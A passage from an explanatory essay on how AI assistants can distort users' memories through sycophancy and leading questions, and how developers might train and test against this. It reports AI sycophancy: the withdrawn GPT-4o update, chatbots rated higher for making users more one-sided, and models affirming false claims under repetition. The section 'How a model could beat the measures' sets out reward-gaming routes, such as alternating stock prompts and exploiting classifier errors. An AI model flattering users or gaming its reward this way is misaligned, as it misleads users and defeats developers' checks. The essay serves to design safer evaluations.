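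Average confidence doesn't show whether people can tell their true memories from their false ones. Suppose two people each report ten details, eight of them true. One is 80% sure of everything. The other is 95% sure of the eight true details and 20% sure of the two false ones. Both have an average confidence of 80%, so neither is overconfident on average, but only the second can tell which memories to trust. The Brier score reflects this difference. For each detail, it takes the gap between the person's confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it and averages the results. The first person scores 0.16 and the second 0.01, where lower is better. An assistant that makes users less sure of their true memories would raise this score, even if it never introduced a false detail.

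The counts also give every detail equal weight, although a wrong napkin colour matters less than a wrong claim about who shouted. Researchers should report a separate count of false details about who did what.

### Why user approval is a poor reward

Developers train assistants partly on what people like. People compare two replies or press a thumbs-up button, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. This works well when people can recognise a good reply. But someone rating a chat about the garden party does not know whether the brother shouted, and the woman herself may not be sure. Both can tell which reply felt more understanding, and that may be "He humiliated you in front of everyone" rather than "I'm sorry this still hurts".

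In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was off.

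User ratings can fail to reveal the harm. In an experiment that Myra Cheng and colleagues published the same year, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would have rewarded the version that made people more one-sided. The study measured people's judgement of the conflict, not their memory of it.

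Sycophancy can also grow during a conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues gave seven models 100 false statements and repeated each one 50 times. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three statements the first time and 18 by the last. Across all repetitions, the affirmation rate ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for ChatGPT 3.5. Newer models have replaced all seven, so these rates are out of date.

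The result for obscure statements may be more lasting. These made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations, perhaps because a model can reject a claim more easily when it knows the subject well. What happened at a private party is very obscure, so if a user keeps repeating that her brother shouted, the model can only compare that claim with what she said at first.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should not be sycophantic by flattering users or simply agreeing with them. It also says they should state their assumptions and express uncertainty. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says Claude should avoid sycophancy, be no more confident than the evidence allows, and protect users' ability to reach their own conclusions.

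These rules cover several of the faults in the garden-party chat, such as confirming a guess or presenting an inference as fact. They fit leading questions less well, because a question doesn't assert anything. Anthropic's document comes closest to covering them, since it also forbids creating false impressions through framing or implication. But that rule concerns attempts to mislead, and an assistant that asks whether the brother shouted is usually trying to help. Developers could cover leading questions with a rule that an assistant should not add details to a user's memory of an event unless the user asks, and should label any it adds.

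### Four ways to train an assistant

| Method | Tried so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | Researchers have told models to ask open questions or avoid a named mistake | Telling a model to track who mentioned each detail first |
| Example dialogues | Researchers have put sample questions in models' instructions and shown videos to human trainees | Training a model on good and bad replies about personal memories |
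| Preference data | Developers use it to shape assistants in general | Pairs of replies that differ only in an added detail |
| Rewards from simulated interviewees | Human trainees have had feedback from avatars | Training a model on its net gain with simulated people |

Instructions are the easiest to change, and they seem to work better when they name a particular fault. Shen and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for follow-up questions with little guidance, and people rated its questions about the same as human interviewers' questions. In a second experiment, they told both GPT-4o and a human analyst which mistake to avoid. People preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of 128 comparisons.

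But a rule that suits one kind of interview can do harm in another. Failing to clarify an unclear answer is a mistake in a software interview, but accepting the answer as it is can be the right response to a vague memory. Instructions from other fields therefore need checking against memory research. They should also be short, because long ones did worse in the informal tests before GPT-4's avatar interviews.

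Examples helped human trainees more than feedback did. After their first avatar interview, Haginoya and colleagues gave some of the professionals feedback on four of their questions and told them what had really happened to the child. Others read advice and watched short videos of good and bad interviews, and the rest got no training. Both trained groups asked more recommended questions in the second interview, but the video group also asked fewer bad questions and learned more true details about the case. Each group had at most 15 people, and the training happened only once, so feedback may need more sessions to work.

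For an assistant, the equivalent would be pairs of replies to the same message, like the good and bad replies in the garden-party conversation. Developers should include difficult moments, such as when the user cries, remembers nothing or demands a guess. A model trained only on calm, cooperative users could learn to ask the right questions but stop as soon as someone gets upset.

Preference data could use similar pairs. Both replies should be equally warm, so that the model doesn't learn to be cold, but only one should add a detail the user hasn't mentioned. Raters should see which details the user introduced, because they can't be expected to remember this from a long chat. Other pairs should favour a useful question over saying nothing.

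Simulated interviewees could provide feedback that real cases cannot, because the developer knows what happened in the simulated case. Such feedback already helps human interviewers. Haginoya and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,208 avatar interviews by 394 people, in which feedback led interviewers to ask better questions, obtain more correct details and reach more correct conclusions. Other studies they cite found that interviewers also improved when interviewing real children, including in some interviews by police officers.

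To train a model this way, a developer would have it interview thousands of simulated people, score each conversation and adjust the model towards the behaviour that scored well. Anugraha and colleagues suggest using their interview score as the reward for this kind of training, but have not tried it. The score rises when the interviewer covers planned topics or discovers new ones, and falls as the interview gets longer. In their tests, a new topic counted twice as much as a planned one. They instruct their coverage judge not to let extra information affect the score.

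That may be reasonable for interviews about office work. When someone is recalling a past event, the new topic could be something they have just invented, and the false details would carry no penalty. Apart from the length penalty, this amounts to setting λ to zero, so it would favour Assistant A. The net gain would be a safer reward, with a further penalty for each detail the assistant introduces. Without that further penalty, a model would not be penalised for suggestions that the simulated person happened to reject.

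### How a model could beat the measures

A model trained to maximise a score tends to exploit the score's weaknesses. With the avatars, "Go on" and "Continue" count as recommended questions and can release details. The program penalises repeated questions, but it compares each question only with the one before it. A model could therefore get every detail from an avatar by alternating between the two phrases, although a real user would soon stop answering.

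Errors in the classifier cause a similar problem. The avatars' program agreed with human coders on only 72% of decisions about whether a question was recommended. A human trainee may ignore one piece of wrong feedback, but a model trained on thousands of conversations could learn the classifier's errors as rules.

An assistant can also avoid introducing details by asking nothing. It would score perfectly on that measure but have a net gain of zero. This is close to the right behaviour for a witness who should write her account alone, though most users would get no help. Developers should therefore require an assistant to do better than a page of written prompts, which helps people remember and also introduces no details about the event.

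Simulated people may be too frank. Ivey and colleagues compared transcripts and found that simulated participants who disliked a question often said so, and the interviewer moved on. Real participants were more likely to keep quiet and complain in the survey afterwards. Simulated users might also object to false details more readily than real people do. If they always object, a model may learn to treat silence as agreement and mistake a polite "Yes, I think so" for confirmation. Some simulated users should therefore go along with suggested details they don't remember, and the assistant should lose points when they do.

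Short tests can miss an assistant becoming more suggestive as a conversation goes on. A developer should run conversations of 50 messages or more, count the details the assistant introduces in each block of ten, and have some simulated users repeat the same doubtful claim throughout. The assistant passes if, at the end, it still attributes the claim to the user ("you've said he shouted") and has not started treating it as fact ("when he shouted").

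A fresh copy of the model could help catch such slips. In the study that Hedrih describes, most of the models corrected their own false statements when shown them in a new conversation, away from the pressure of the old one. Before an assistant gives the woman a summary, a fresh copy could compare it with her messages and list every detail that she did not mention first. The check could still fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only four errors, the fewest in the study, but corrected none of them. The check would also miss any detail that she repeated from a conversation with another chatbot the week before.
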